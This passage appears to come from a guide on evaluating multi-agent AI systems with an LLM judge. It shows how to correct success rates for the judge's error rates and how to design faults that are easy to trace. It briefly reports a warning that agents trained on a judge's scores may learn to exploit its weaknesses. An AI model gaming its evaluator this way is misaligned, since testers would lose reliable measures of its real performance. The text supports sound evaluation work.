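In the second row, the judge's two kinds of mistake happen to cancel out on clean runs but not on perturbed ones, so the judge misses a quarter of the loss. In the third row, the perturbation produces more convincing failures, and the judge misses most of the loss.

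If the tester knows how often the judge is wrong, it's possible to correct the result:

True success rate = (observed rate − b) / (a − b)

Here a is the share of successful runs that the judge passes, and b is the share of failed runs that it passes. In the second row, the perturbed score becomes (0.71 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 0.68.

The correction works only if a and b are right for the condition being tested. The 2025 guide by Reid and colleagues recommends comparing the judge with human reviewers, and repeating the comparison whenever the tasks, the topology, the agents' models or the judge changes. The example suggests that testers should also repeat it for each kind of perturbation. Even after people check 100 failed runs, b remains fairly uncertain. If the judge passed 20 of them, b is probably between about 12% and 28%.

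Using the same model as both judge and agent makes the problem worse, because the judge may make the same mistake it is supposed to catch. In their 2026 guide, Reid and colleagues also warn that a judge may be too agreeable towards the system, and that agents trained on a judge's scores may learn to exploit its weaknesses. A judge from a different company would help, but different models still share many errors.

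Testers can design the fault to avoid some of these judgements. To measure containment, for example, they could change the hotel price to an unusual figure such as 613.47 euros, then use a text search to find every later message that repeats it. The search would miss an agent that rejected the hotel as too expensive without repeating the price, so people would still need to read a sample of the runs.
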